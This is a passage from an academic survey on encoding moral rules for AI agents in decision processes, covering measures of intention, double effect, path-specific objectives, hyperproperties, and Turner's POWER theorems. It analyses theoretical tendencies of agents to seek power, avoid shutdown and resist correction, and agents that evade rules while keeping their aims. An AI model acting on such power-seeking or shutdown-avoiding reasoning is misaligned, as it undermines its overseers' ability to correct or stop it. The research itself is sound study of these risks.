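In their case study, a simulated car hit a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocked the view. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its average scope of agency was 0.18, below the 0.5 they required for a verdict. They then varied the road, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 scenarios, the average quotient rose to 0.84 and the average scope of agency to 0.50, which they counted as evidence that the car meant to hit the pedestrian. Another driving policy ended with a quotient of 0.14, which they counted as evidence against intention. For a third, the quotient was 0.53 after 100 scenarios, and the verdict was still undecided.

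The helper and the exposer both score 1 for making the secret public, because both disclose it. Varying whether the doctor already knows would distinguish them, but someone has to think of doing so. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe what the agent believes, and they claim to provide only incomplete evidence of intention.

The measure can also count allowing an outcome as evidence of intending it. Suppose an agent withholds the secret, the colleague leaks it with probability 0.9, and the comparison policies include stopping him. The agent's quotient at "talk" is then 0.9, above the 0.75 that counted as evidence of intention, although the agent only let the colleague speak. If the modeller leaves "stop" out of the comparison, the scope of agency falls to 0.1 and the measure gives no verdict. A later version, in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), still relies on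 a chosen set of comparable policies.

### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect permits the helper to disclose the secret if the worker's treatment matters more than the friend's privacy, because the helper foresees the publicity without intending it. The exposer may not disclose it, because the exposer intends the publicity as an end.

A third agent, the campaigner, shows that a modeller needs the causal graph as well as the utilities to work out what an agent intends. The doctor already knows about the solvent, but the hospital will pay for the treatment only if there is a public outcry. The campaigner has the helper's utility function, x, and discloses the secret to cause the outcry. If the secret were going to become public anyway, the treatment would follow and withholding would be just as good. The campaigner therefore intends publicity as a means, and the doctrine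 forbids the disclosure.

The verdict also depends on how finely the graph divides events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a trolley case in which the side track loops back towards the five people, so the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the loop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, an agent who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it has a single variable for his death, the agent intends to kill him. The campaigner could likewise claim to have intended only that the crowd hear its words, not that the secret become public. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) develops a logic that rejects several principles by which someone who intends one thing must also intend what follows from it. This protects the helper from being accused of intending side effects, but it would also support the campaigner's excuse.

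Some philosophers deny that intention has this role. In "Self-Defense" (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She thinks it would be absurd to reply that it depends on what he would intend. In the solvent case, if only the exposer can reach the doctor, the doctrine forbids it to speak, so the worker goes untreated. Yet the worker and the friend would fare the same whether the exposer or the helper spoke. Thomson would say that the exposer's motive reflects badly on the exposer but doesn't affect whether it may speak.

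T. M. Scanlon largely agrees in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He explains that intentions can still seem to matter partly because they help to predict what somebody will do next. If the doctor doesn't come, the exposer may go to a journalist instead. A modeller can forbid that further disclosure with act labels and memory, without mentioning intention. Scanlon allows exceptions in which other people rely on an agent's apparent intentions, as when somebody makes a promise without meaning to keep it. That exception would apply to the action "promise" at "start". Otherwise, if Thomson and Scanlon are right, the helper and the exposer should have the same mask. Those who accept double effect need a way to treat them differently.

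### Removing a causal path from the objective

One way is to change the agent's objective. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use "delicate" to describe parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a user's political beliefs. Their agent evaluates each action as if the delicate part would develop as it would under a default action, so it counts only the effects on its reward that do not pass through that part.

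Publicity is the delicate part of the solvent case. If the default is "withhold" and there is no colleague, the agent calculates as if y will be 0 whatever it does.

| Agent | Value of disclosing | Value of withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | 1 | 0 |
| Exposer | 0 | 0 |
| Campaigner | 0 | 0 |

Only the helper still has a reason to disclose, which fits the doctrine's ban on intending the bad effect. A penalty on the state "public" gave the agent a reason to silence the colleague. If we bring him back here, the agent has no such reason, because stopping him would matter only through publicity.

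Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a small simulation. An agent can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects the reward of 10. When the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, so it can benefit from a change that it has no reason to cause.

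However, the method removes a motive for an act that remains available. The exposer is indifferent between disclosing and withholding, so a gain of 0.01 from telling an entertaining story would make it disclose. Unlike double effect, the objective does not require the good effects to outweigh the bad. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. A secret is not stable, because one careless remark can make it public. In their second experiment, a simulated recommender system had no incentive to change its users' preferences. The preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were random.

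The method also needs a default action, which raises the same problems as the baselines for doing and allowing. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects the method relies on, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. The designer must also draw the causal graph and decide which parts of the world are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

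### Storing a declared plan

The modeller can leave the agent's objective unchanged and instead make the agent commit to a plan, which is stored in the state. Before the conversation, the agent declares "treat" or "expose", and the mask permits disclosure only under "treat". Even then, the mask removes acts that the plan doesn't call for, such as telling a journalist or telling the doctor what the doctor already knows. Four world states, two memory states for the promise and three values for the plan (including "none yet") make 24 augmented states.

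For some machines, the stored plan is the intention. Programs with a "belief-desire-intention" design choose their actions based on explicitly represented intentions, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues note that an investigator can read these in the code. They contrast such programs with systems trained by machine learning, whose intentions are not explicitly present.

For an agent that maximises utility, declaring a plan is just another action. The exposer gets 1 if it declares "treat" and then discloses, and 0 if it declares "expose", because the mask then removes disclosure, so it declares "treat". This commitment still stops the exposer from going on to a journalist, but only by restricting its acts. Wherever the two plans call for the same acts, the exposer can follow the permitted plan for its own reasons. A rule against insincere declarations would have to identify the intention behind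 the declaration, which is the original problem.

### Comparing histories

A rule about the whole set of histories that a policy can produce can sometimes distinguish the agents, although a rule about single histories cannot. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term for such rules. An ordinary rule is a set of permitted histories, and a system obeys it if all its histories belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted *sets* of histories. One example, from computer security, is the rule that commands from users with a high security clearance must not affect what users with a low clearance can observe. Whether one history is acceptable then depends on which other histories the system can produce.

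Suppose the waiting room is sometimes empty, so that only the doctor hears the secret, and speaking has a tiny cost. The modeller could require

Pr(disclose | crowded room) ≤ Pr(disclose | empty room)

The helper discloses in both rooms, so it complies. The exposer and the campaigner disclose only to a crowd, so they violate the rule. The rule should not require the two probabilities to be equal, because that would also forbid a considerate agent from waiting until the room was empty.

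An ordinary mask cannot enforce the inequality, because it depends only on the history so far. Whether the agent may speak to the crowd depends on what it would do in an empty room that it might never enter, so a program has to check the whole policy. Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*, present a logic for comparing policies, which can express, for example, whether moving into the opposite lane when a car is approaching raises the probability of an accident. They prove that no algorithm can check every formula of the logic. But Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, show that rules that only compare the probabilities of reaching certain states are much easier to check, often in polynomial time. The inequality can take this form if the state records the disclosure.

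Other researchers look for policies that satisfy hyperproperties. *Deductive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (Andriushchenko, Bartocci and colleagues, 2023) searches a family of policies and discards groups of policies that cannot comply. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) turns a formula into rewards and trains agents to make compliance more likely. Like restraining bolts, HypRL does not guarantee compliance.

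Clarkson and Schneider point out that restricting a system never makes it break an ordinary rule about histories, but can make it break a hyperproperty. If the hospital forbids conversations in the empty waiting room, the helper's probability of disclosing there drops to 0. Its disclosures in the crowded room then violate the inequality, although its reasons have not changed.

The exposer can also comply without giving up its aim. If the room is crowded half the time, disclosing in both rooms earns the exposer 1/2 minus the penalty for speaking, while never disclosing earns 0, so it discloses in both and makes the secret public as often as before. A more detailed rule could compare more situations. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) shows how to write counterfactual conditions over sets of histories, using a measure of how similar histories are. But an agent that knows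 which situations the rule compares can adapt its policy to those too.

### When the rule changes the agent's reasons

The exposer now speaks in the empty room only because the rule about reasons makes this a condition of speaking to a crowd.

A penalty on intention can even lead to a contradiction. Suppose the modeller subtracts c from the exposer's utility if it discloses intending to make the secret public, and applies Ward and colleagues' test to the utility that includes this penalty. Let c = 2, and suppose the exposer discloses.

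- If it does not intend publicity, there is no penalty and disclosing is worth 1. Guaranteeing publicity would make withholding worth 1 as well, so by the test it does intend publicity.
- If it does intend publicity, disclosing is worth 1 − 2 = −1. Withholding is worth 0, which is already better without guaranteeing anything. The smallest sufficient set of outcomes is empty, so by the test it does not intend publicity.

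The same happens for any c of 1 or more. If c is below 1, the test consistently classifies the exposer as intending publicity, but disclosing is still worth 1 − c, which is more than 0, so the penalty is too small to prevent it.

In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) treat an agent's decision rule as a variable that can depend on the other rules of the game. They note that these dependencies are often circular and can have several solutions, which correspond to different equilibria. The penalty on intention creates a circular dependency with no solution.

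The modeller can avoid the contradiction by applying the test to the exposer's utility without the penalty. The exposer then counts as intending publicity whatever c is, and any c above 1 deters it. But the modeller must know what the agent would want without the penalty. A modeller who wrote the agent's utility function knows this, but could instead have given publicity no value. That would be enough for the exposer, but the campaigner, which values publicity only as a means, would still need a path-specific objective. If the agent learned its goals in training, the modeller has to infer them from behaviour, and the penalty gives an exposer a reason to behave like a helper.

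## How power is measured on a state space

Memory states, act labels stored in the state and masks all change which states an agent can reach from a given point, and the best-known formal measure of an agent's power depends on which states it can reach. Turner and colleagues base this measure on a prominent view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They define the power of a state in an MDP as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions.

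### Visit distributions

The theory describes an agent's options by where each policy takes it. Let e(s) be a list with a 1 for state s and a 0 for every other state. The visit distribution of policy π from state s is

f(π, s) = E[e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s

Each entry of f(π, s) is the discounted number of visits to one state, and the entries add up to 1/(1 − γ). The value of the policy is the sum of each entry times that state's reward, so V(s, π) = f(π, s) · R.

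In the original secret example, without the colleague, there are two visit distributions from "start":

| Choice at "talk" | Visits to "start" | "talk" | "public" | "private" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| disclose | 1 | γ | γ²/(1 − γ) | 0 |
| withhold | 1 | γ | 0 | γ²/(1 − γ) |

Whether the agent promised leaves no trace in the visits. Turner and colleagues write F(s) for the set of visit distributions available from s.

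They also exclude visit distributions that are never the only best choice under any reward function. For example, an agent that can stay in either of two states never does strictly better by alternating between them. They call the remaining set Fₙ(s).

### POWER

For a given distribution over reward functions, the POWER of a state is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V∗(s) − R(s)]

where the expectation is over reward functions. The agent is already in s and can do nothing about it, so Turner and colleagues subtract the reward for being there. The discounted visits that remain add up to γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front rescales them to add up to 1. Without it, the measure would generally grow without limit as γ approached 1.

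Suppose we draw the reward of each state independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. In a terminal state such as "public", the agent collects the same reward for ever, so

POWER(public) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[γR(public)/(1 − γ)] = E[R(public)] = 1/2

At "talk" the agent can go to whichever of the two end states has the higher reward, and stay there. The POWER of "talk" is therefore the expected maximum of two uniform draws. Both draws are below x with probability x², so the mean of the larger draw is 2/3. With n such end states, POWER is n/(n + 1).

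From "start", the agent must first pass through "talk", whose reward it can't influence, so the POWER of "start" is (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, or 0.65 at γ = 0.9.

Chance reduces POWER if it limits what the agent can bring about. If the colleague leaks a withheld secret with probability p, and the agent can't stop him, POWER at "talk" falls to 1/2 + (1 − p)/6. If the agent can stop him, POWER stays at 2/3, because the agent can still bring about either ending.

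An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with at least as much POWER on average. Such an action is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. On the podcast AXRP, Turner gives the example of an agent that can teleport to every place on earth but one. It could spend a step upgrading its device to reach the last place too, but for most destinations, going straight there is better.

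### Permutations, orbits and "most"

POWER depends on which reward functions the modeller averages over. If all of them reward only the terminal state "public", that state has as much POWER as any state can have. Turner and colleagues therefore look for comparisons that still hold when the rewards change.

A permutation φ rearranges which states get which rewards, and the orbit of a reward function is the set of all its rearrangements. The orbit of a distribution over reward functions is defined the same way. One quantity is at least as great as another for *most* reward functions, written ≥most, if in every orbit it is greater at least as often as it is smaller.

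In the secret example, a reward function that assigns 1 to one of the four states and 0 to the others has an orbit of four members, one for each state that could hold the reward. "Talk" has more POWER than "public" when the reward is on "private", and the two are equal in the other three cases. This orbit meets the definition of "most" because ties don't count against it. In general, the definition guarantees only that the first quantity is greater than or equal to the second in at least half of each orbit.

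If we draw every state's reward independently from the same distribution, as above, rearranging the states doesn't change the joint distribution. The orbit then has a single member, and "most" becomes an ordinary inequality. In other cases, "most" behaves more like a majority vote, and majorities can be cyclic. Showing that one state ranks above a second for most reward functions, and the second above a third, therefore doesn't establish how the first compares with the third.

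### Why more options mean more POWER

In one room, the agent can stay at state u or step to v, but from v it must return to u. In another, it can stay at either x or y and move between them. If φ swaps u with x and v with y, it maps the agent's options at u to a subset of its options at x. From x, the agent can also move to y and stay there. Turner and colleagues say that F(x) contains a copy of F(u). With uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, the POWER of u is about 0.59 and that of x is 2/3.

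Proposition 6.6 generalises the example. If φ is a swap of states and φFₙ(s′) ⊆ F(s), then

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1

To see why, suppose that some reward function R gives u a higher optimal value than x. Write φR for the same rewards after the swap. Then

V∗(x; φR) ≥ V∗(u; R) > V∗(x; R) ≥ V∗(u; φR)

The first inequality holds because, after the swap, an agent at x can collect whatever an agent at u could collect before. The last inequality holds because an agent at u can now collect only what was available at x. Every reward function that favours u therefore has a partner that favours x, and no two share a partner, because repeating the swap restores the original. So the reward functions that favour u can't outnumber those that favour x. The swap also exchanges the rewards of u and x, so the argument still works when we subtract those rewards to get POWER.

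The condition is demanding, and a comparison can hold even where the proposition doesn't apply. When γ is below 1, the condition doesn't cover "talk" and "public", because the agent has to leave "talk" but stays in "public" from the outset, and relabelling can't turn one pattern of visits into the other. Yet "talk" has at least as much POWER for every reward function, since an agent there can always go to "public".

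Proposition 6.9 concerns actions. Write F(s, a) for the visit distributions from s that begin with action a. If F(s, a) contains a copy of F(s, a′), two conclusions follow for every γ from 0 to 1, each with its own condition:

- If the agent can't return to s after a′, then a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ for most distributions over reward functions.
- If the agent can reach the states that follow a or a′ only by taking one of those actions, or an equivalent one, at s, then P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal).

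On AXRP, Turner gives the example of someone with errands to run who can either ask a friend for a lift or tell the friend to get out of their life. After telling the friend to go, the person can still do many of the same things, but not those that need a lift.

### Average reward and shutdown

Theorem 6.13 drops most of the exact matching by considering agents that care only about average reward in the long run. What happens on the way then stops mattering, and each policy comes down to the share of time it eventually spends in each state:

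d(π, s) = limit of (1 − γ)f(π, s) as γ approaches 1

Let D and D′ be two sets of these long-run distributions, where D contains a copy of D′. Suppose also that the agent's other non-dominated long-run distributions involve none of the states in D or D′. Then

P(some member of D is optimal) ≥most P(some member of D′ is optimal)

To apply this to shutdown, suppose the agent can also switch itself off at "start", which leads to a terminal state "off". It can now end in "public", "private" or "off". The set {public, private} contains a copy of {off}, so ending in "public" or "private" is optimal for most reward functions. If the five states have five different rewards, there are 120 permutations of those rewards. "Off" is the best ending in 40 of them, and one of the other two is best in the remaining 80.

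Corollary 6.14 applies to any single state in which the agent can stay. If the agent could stay in another state instead, then for most reward functions the policy that maximises average reward doesn't end up in the first state. The agent can still visit that state. For example, a robot may pause in the middle of a room as long as it doesn't remain there for ever. But an agent can't leave a terminal state, so it can avoid staying there only by never entering. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

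Thorstad presents this as holding at every discount rate, which goes beyond what they proved, and it fails in our example. Let the five rewards be 1,000, 999, 990, 900 and 0, and let γ = 0.5. Switching off is then worth R(off), apart from a factor common to both options, and continuing is worth the average of R(talk) and the better of R(public) and R(private). Of the 120 permutations, 70 make switching off strictly better and 50 make continuing better. The zero is the main reason, because an agent that continues can't avoid "talk" if the zero falls there. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, a list of rewards with wide enough gaps gives the same 70 to 50 split.

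The shutdown result also depends on how the modeller represents endings. In Pac-Man, where a ghost can kill the player at once, the argument counts many "game over" screens that the player could reach by surviving. Turner agreed on AXRP that if every game ends on the same screen, agents maximising average reward need not tend to stay alive. Thorstad reverses the example by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that agents will tend to enter it. Thorstad grants that a sophisticated agent might value all the states of Dreamland alike and treat them as one shutdown state, but then counting states reveals little about what the agent will do.

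### Assumptions that an encoding touches

| Assumption | Where the theory uses it | How an encoding can disturb it |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | permutations rearrange a finite list | a counter for unlimited debt has infinitely many values |
| The agent observes the full state | a policy chooses by the current state | the agent must also observe the memory state |
| Rewards depend on states | value is f(π, s) · R | act labels and goals over whole histories need a richer state |
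| Every action is available everywhere | F(s) includes every policy | a mask removes actions |
| Policies are optimal | POWER uses V∗ | an agent may learn a rule imperfectly |
| All permutations count equally | "most" compares numbers of permutations | some permutations reward breaking the rule, and a designer may think these unlikely |

Turner and colleagues point out that some policy buys the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. If an agent could reach five terminal states but has discovered only three of them, then with uniform rewards and γ = 1, its POWER is 3/4 on the second version and 5/6 on the original. On the second version, an agent can therefore gain power by learning more about the world, even if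 it stays in the same state.

### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

The swap argument uses very little about optimality. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace it with a condition on how an agent's choices respond to its settings. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that the agent chooses an outcome in set A when θ is, for example, its utility function. The agent is retargetable from A to B if some permutation φ reverses every preference for A:

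p(A | θ) > p(B | θ) implies p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ)

Then p(B | θ) ≥most p(A | θ), by the same pairing as before. If n permutations have this effect and never produce the same setting twice, each setting that favours A has n partners that favour B, so settings that favour B are at least n times as common in every orbit. This proves the 2021 paper's conjecture that an action leading to 500 times as many options is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

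Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the result with a Pac-Man player who can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so there are six permutations.

| How the agent chooses | Survival more likely | Death more likely | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At random, with odds that rise exponentially with utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
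| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The last agent meets the definition of "most" even though it is indifferent between survival and death in four cases out of six.

An agent that makes the same choice whatever its utility function is not retargetable. For example, an agent that always withholds the secret can't be retargeted towards disclosing it. An agent may also not be retargetable because it isn't capable enough. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so no change to the rewards can send it elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms might stay in the first room for a key, but it would leave to fetch a sword if the designer swapped the two items' rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so more inclined to seek power.

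In his dissertation, which brings the two papers together, Turner (2022) suggests that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". A count of permutations supports this claim about probability only if we have some reason to treat the permutations as equally likely. Turner and Tadepalli also warn that training with a reward function doesn't necessarily produce an agent whose goal is to maximise it.

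Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They assume that training picks one of these goals at random and that no reward is negative. The agent then enters a new situation from which it can't reach any state it visited in training. Rearranging the rewards of unvisited states doesn't affect whether a goal fits the training, so the swap argument still applies. Let n be the number of reachable states that the agent could visit repeatedly, with an expected discounted number of visits above 1. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals then lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

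They also assume that the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, whereas Turner and colleagues let it collect that reward for ever. In our example, at γ = 0.6, 70 of the 120 permutations of the rewards from 1,000 down to 0 still favour switching off if the agent goes on collecting the reward for "off". If it collects that reward only once, all 120 favour continuing.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) models agents that move through finite decision trees and care only about the final outcome, with no discounting or per-step rewards. Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but proves that no such all-purpose goal can rank every pair of options. In many situations, the theory therefore makes no prediction without information about what the agent wants. Tarsney expects it to predict more for agents that have a good chance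 of gaining near-absolute power. His agents rank the options ahead of them without regard to their past choices, so a promise matters only if the modeller includes it in the outcomes.

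## What added memory does to measured power

The effect of a recorded promise on POWER depends mainly on which goals are included in the average. A world goal is a reward function that depends only on the world state, so R(s, q) = R(s) for every memory state q. A record goal may also depend on q. For example, a world goal can reward keeping the secret private, while a record goal can also reward having kept or broken the promise.

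For the worked figures, we draw rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. World goals get one draw for each world state, copied to all its memory states. Record goals get a separate draw for each augmented state.

### Goals about the world alone

For world goals, memory without a rule changes nothing. Let V∗(s) be the optimal value of a world state in the original MDP and V∗(s, q) the optimal value of an augmented state. Any policy for the original MDP also works in the augmented one, where it ignores q, so V∗(s, q) is at least V∗(s). Conversely, a policy on augmented states is also a policy on histories of the original MDP, and none of those beats the best stationary policy, so V∗(s, q) is at most V∗(s). The two values are therefore equal, and

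POWER((s, q), γ) = POWER(s, γ)

This holds for each world goal separately, so it doesn't depend on the uniform draws. POWER also stays the same however many memory states the automaton has.

A mask can lower POWER but never raise it. The policies that obey the mask are a subset of all policies, and the maximum over a subset cannot exceed the maximum over the full set. This holds for every reward function, and therefore for the average, for both record goals and world goals. The comparison requires only that the mask leave at least one action in every augmented state.

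The rule lowers POWER at a state if it excludes every optimal policy from that state for a positive share of goals. Otherwise, POWER stays the same.

The proof assumes a fixed transition function T. Suppose the friend confides only in agents that can't break a promise. Installing the mask then changes how the friend behaves, and the agent may reach states it couldn't reach before. Its POWER could rise, but the modeller would have to change T to represent the friend's response.

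### Goals that depend on the record

With record goals, one world state can count as several. Take a deterministic MDP in which the agent always settles in a terminal state, or ending, where its memory no longer changes. As γ tends to 1, only the endings affect POWER, and a state from which the agent can reach k of them has POWER k/(k + 1). With memory added, the agent can still reach each ending with at least one memory state, so there are at least k augmented endings. If it can reach the same ending with two different memory states, there are more than k and POWER rises. Otherwise, POWER stays the same.

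Part of the rise comes from a change of scale. Turner and colleagues prove that a state's POWER cannot exceed the expected maximum reward over all states. With uniform rewards and N states, this ceiling is N/(N + 1), so it rises from 4/5 for the secret example's four world states to 8/9 for its eight augmented states.

Memory that keeps changing can instead lower POWER. Suppose the agent remembers only whether the number of steps so far is odd or even. After disclosing, it alternates forever between two versions of "public", so its long-run reward is the average of two draws. The same is true of "private". These averages vary less than single draws, so the agent gains less from being able to choose the better one. POWER at "talk" falls from 2/3 to 37/60, or about 0.62, as γ tends to 1. Memory raises POWER for record goals only when the agent has some control over what the memory ends up containing.

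Memory also makes reversible acts irreversible. Turner and colleagues show that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which vanishes as γ tends to 1. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two rooms, A and B, or walk to the other, both rooms have POWER 2/3 in the limit. Now suppose a bit records whether the agent has ever entered B, and the agent's goal can depend on this bit. From A with the bit at 0, the agent can settle in A without having entered B, in B, or in A after visiting B, so POWER is 3/4. Once it enters B, it can still walk back to A but can't reset the bit, so only the last two options remain and POWER falls to 2/3.

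### The promised secret

We return to the original version of the secret, without the colleague, and keep the promise bit until the end. The results below are limits as γ tends to 1.

| | World goals, no rule | World goals, rule | Record goals, no rule | Record goals, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER at "start" | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| POWER after promising | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| POWER after declining | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
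| Share of goals for which declining is optimal | all | all | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Share of goals for which promising is optimal | all | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

For world goals, the two endings are "public" and "private". The rule doesn't lower the agent's POWER at "start", because the agent can decline to promise and then choose either ending. If it promises, only "private" remains, and POWER drops to the mean of a single draw. Without the rule, promising and declining are equally good for every world goal. The rule makes declining strictly better for the half of goals that favour "public" and leaves the two equally good for the rest.

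Record goals distinguish four endings: "public" and "private", each with or without a promise. The rule removes (public, 1), the public ending with a promise. Each of the remaining three is equally likely to have the highest reward, and the agent reaches two of them by declining to promise. Removing an ending cannot raise POWER, and here the mask lowers it at "start" from 4/5 to 3/4. But the mask also raises the share of goals for which declining is optimal, from 1/2 to 2/3.

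So the rule against breaking promises gives the agent a reason not to make them. This is partly because promising brings no benefit in this example. If the friend rewarded a promise by making one more ending available, an agent that had promised would again have two endings to choose from and a POWER of 2/3.

The agent also gains from getting out of a promise. Suppose that the friend releases it with probability r before the conversation. For world goals, POWER after promising is then

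(1 − r)/2 + 2r/3 = 1/2 + r/6

An agent that could raise r, by honest persuasion or by threats, would gain POWER by doing so. This is close to the norm avoidance that Alcaraz describes.

The rule reduces the agent's POWER less if we bring back the colleague, who leaks a withheld secret with probability p. An agent that has promised may either withhold the secret or stop the colleague. It stops him if its goal favours "private", and withholds if its goal favours "public", since he may then leak the secret. Its POWER is 1/2 + p/6, which at p = 0.9 is 0.65, almost as much as without the rule. An agent-neutral rule that required the agent to keep the secret from getting out would leave only "stop", and a POWER of 1/2 for any p. The agent-relative rule leaves the agent more POWER, but some of that POWER comes from being able to let the colleague reveal the secret when the agent may not reveal it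 itself.

The figures for record goals also depend on which automaton the modeller uses to encode the rule. The smallest one forbids exactly the same acts as the larger one, but it stops recording the promise once the conversation is over, so there is only one "public" state and one "private" state. POWER at "start" is then 2/3 for record goals too, with or without the rule. With the smallest automaton and the rule, declining is strictly better for three quarters of record goals as γ approaches 1. For half of all goals, "public" is better than "private", and the agent can reach it only by declining. For the other half, the agent does best to end in "private", which it can reach whether it promises or declines. The better choice then depends on the rewards for the two versions of "talk", and declining is better for half of these goals.

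POWER poorly measures how much a rule removes once the agent has many options. Suppose there are ten secrets, and for each one the agent promises or declines, then later discloses or withholds. For record goals, the rule cuts the number of endings from 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. That removes 94% of the endings, but POWER at the start only falls from 0.999999 to 0.999983. The rule's effect on what the agent does is easier to see. Under the rule, declining to promise is part of the best plan for any one secret for 2/3 of goals, but making no promises is best for only (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, of goals.

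### Goals over whole histories

Goals can also depend on the whole past, not just on a memory state. Turner and Tadepalli let an outcome be either a single state or a whole trajectory, and their counting argument works the same way in both cases. With trajectories, how strongly the argument favours keeping options open depends on which trajectories a goal can distinguish.

Turner illustrates this with an agent that watches a small black-and-white image. In the simplest version, the image has 2 × 2 pixels, and the agent flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and its later actions don't affect what it sees. If it flips the second pixel instead, it can carry on as normal. Turner compares three types of goal.

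The first type is a utility function over observation histories, the sequences of images that the agent sees. An agent that dies can see only one sequence. An agent that survives can choose among 4⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10²⁹, because it has 49 choices left, each with four options that lead to different next images. For every utility function, at least 4⁴⁹ of every 4⁴⁹ + 1 permutations make flipping the second pixel at least as good as dying.

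Goals over states give a much weaker tendency. Here the state consists of the image, the time and whether the agent is alive. The agent stays in its final state for ever and maximises average reward, so earlier images don't matter. Turner counts 16 possible final images for an agent that survives, one for each way of colouring four pixels. But 50 flips always leave an even number of pixels changed, so the agent can reach only 8 of them. This lowers the guaranteed share from 16/17 to 8/9, which is still a clear majority.

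The tendency to favour survival disappears when goals are defined over action-observation histories. Such a goal can distinguish two sequences of actions even if the agent sees the same images after both. A dead agent can still choose among 4⁴⁹ sequences of ineffective actions, and each counts as a different history. Each history that begins with dying can be paired with one that begins with surviving. Swapping the utilities within each pair turns every goal that favours survival into one that favours death, and the reverse. Turner concludes that optimal behaviour for a randomly chosen goal of this type would look like random twitching.

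| What the goal depends on | Options after dying | Options after surviving | Share of permutations that favour survival | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation history | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | at least 4⁴⁹/(4⁴⁹ + 1) | strong |
| State | 1 | 8 | at least 8/9 | moderate |
| Action-observation history | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | 1/2 | none |

Ties count in favour of survival in the shares, except in the last row, which assumes a deterministic environment and a goal with a single best history. Turner expects no interesting tendency in random environments either, but did not prove this.

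A modeller can produce the same effect inside an MDP by recording every action in the state. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner quotes a critic who imagines a student writing about everything she does in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. The graph of states becomes a tree with the same number of branches everywhere, and according to the critic all states then have equal POWER. In a finite tree, only states at the same depth have exactly equal POWER. In the secret example with record goals and no rule, the two versions of "talk" both have POWER 2/3, but "start", which comes before them, has 4/5.

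The critic concludes that POWER depends on arbitrary modelling decisions. Turner replies that the modeller isn't free to choose the states. An agent's designers decide how to encode its observations and actions, and these encodings, together with how the world responds, determine the MDP. Someone who models Pac-Man's red ghost as 5 googolplex different endings is making a testable but false claim about the encoding.

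This is a good reply about an agent that already exists. But a designer who adds a promise bit so that the agent can follow a rule changes what the agent observes, so on Turner's own account the agent then faces a different MDP. The reply also leaves open which of the goals that could depend on the new bit should count.

Memory can even reverse the result about shutdown. Suppose the agent can switch itself off at "start" with any of ten buttons and remembers only which button it pressed. For record goals, ten of the twelve endings are versions of "off", so switching off is best for 5/6 of goals as γ tends to 1. For world goals, "off" is still one of three endings, so switching off is best for 1/3 of goals. Thorstad's Dreamland example produces a similar reversal, and an agent that values all of Dreamland's states equally in effect has a world goal.

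### How a prohibition prunes the tree

Goals over complete action-observation histories do not favour one action over another as long as every action leaves the same number of histories open. A history-dependent prohibition makes these numbers unequal because it removes more histories after some actions than after others.

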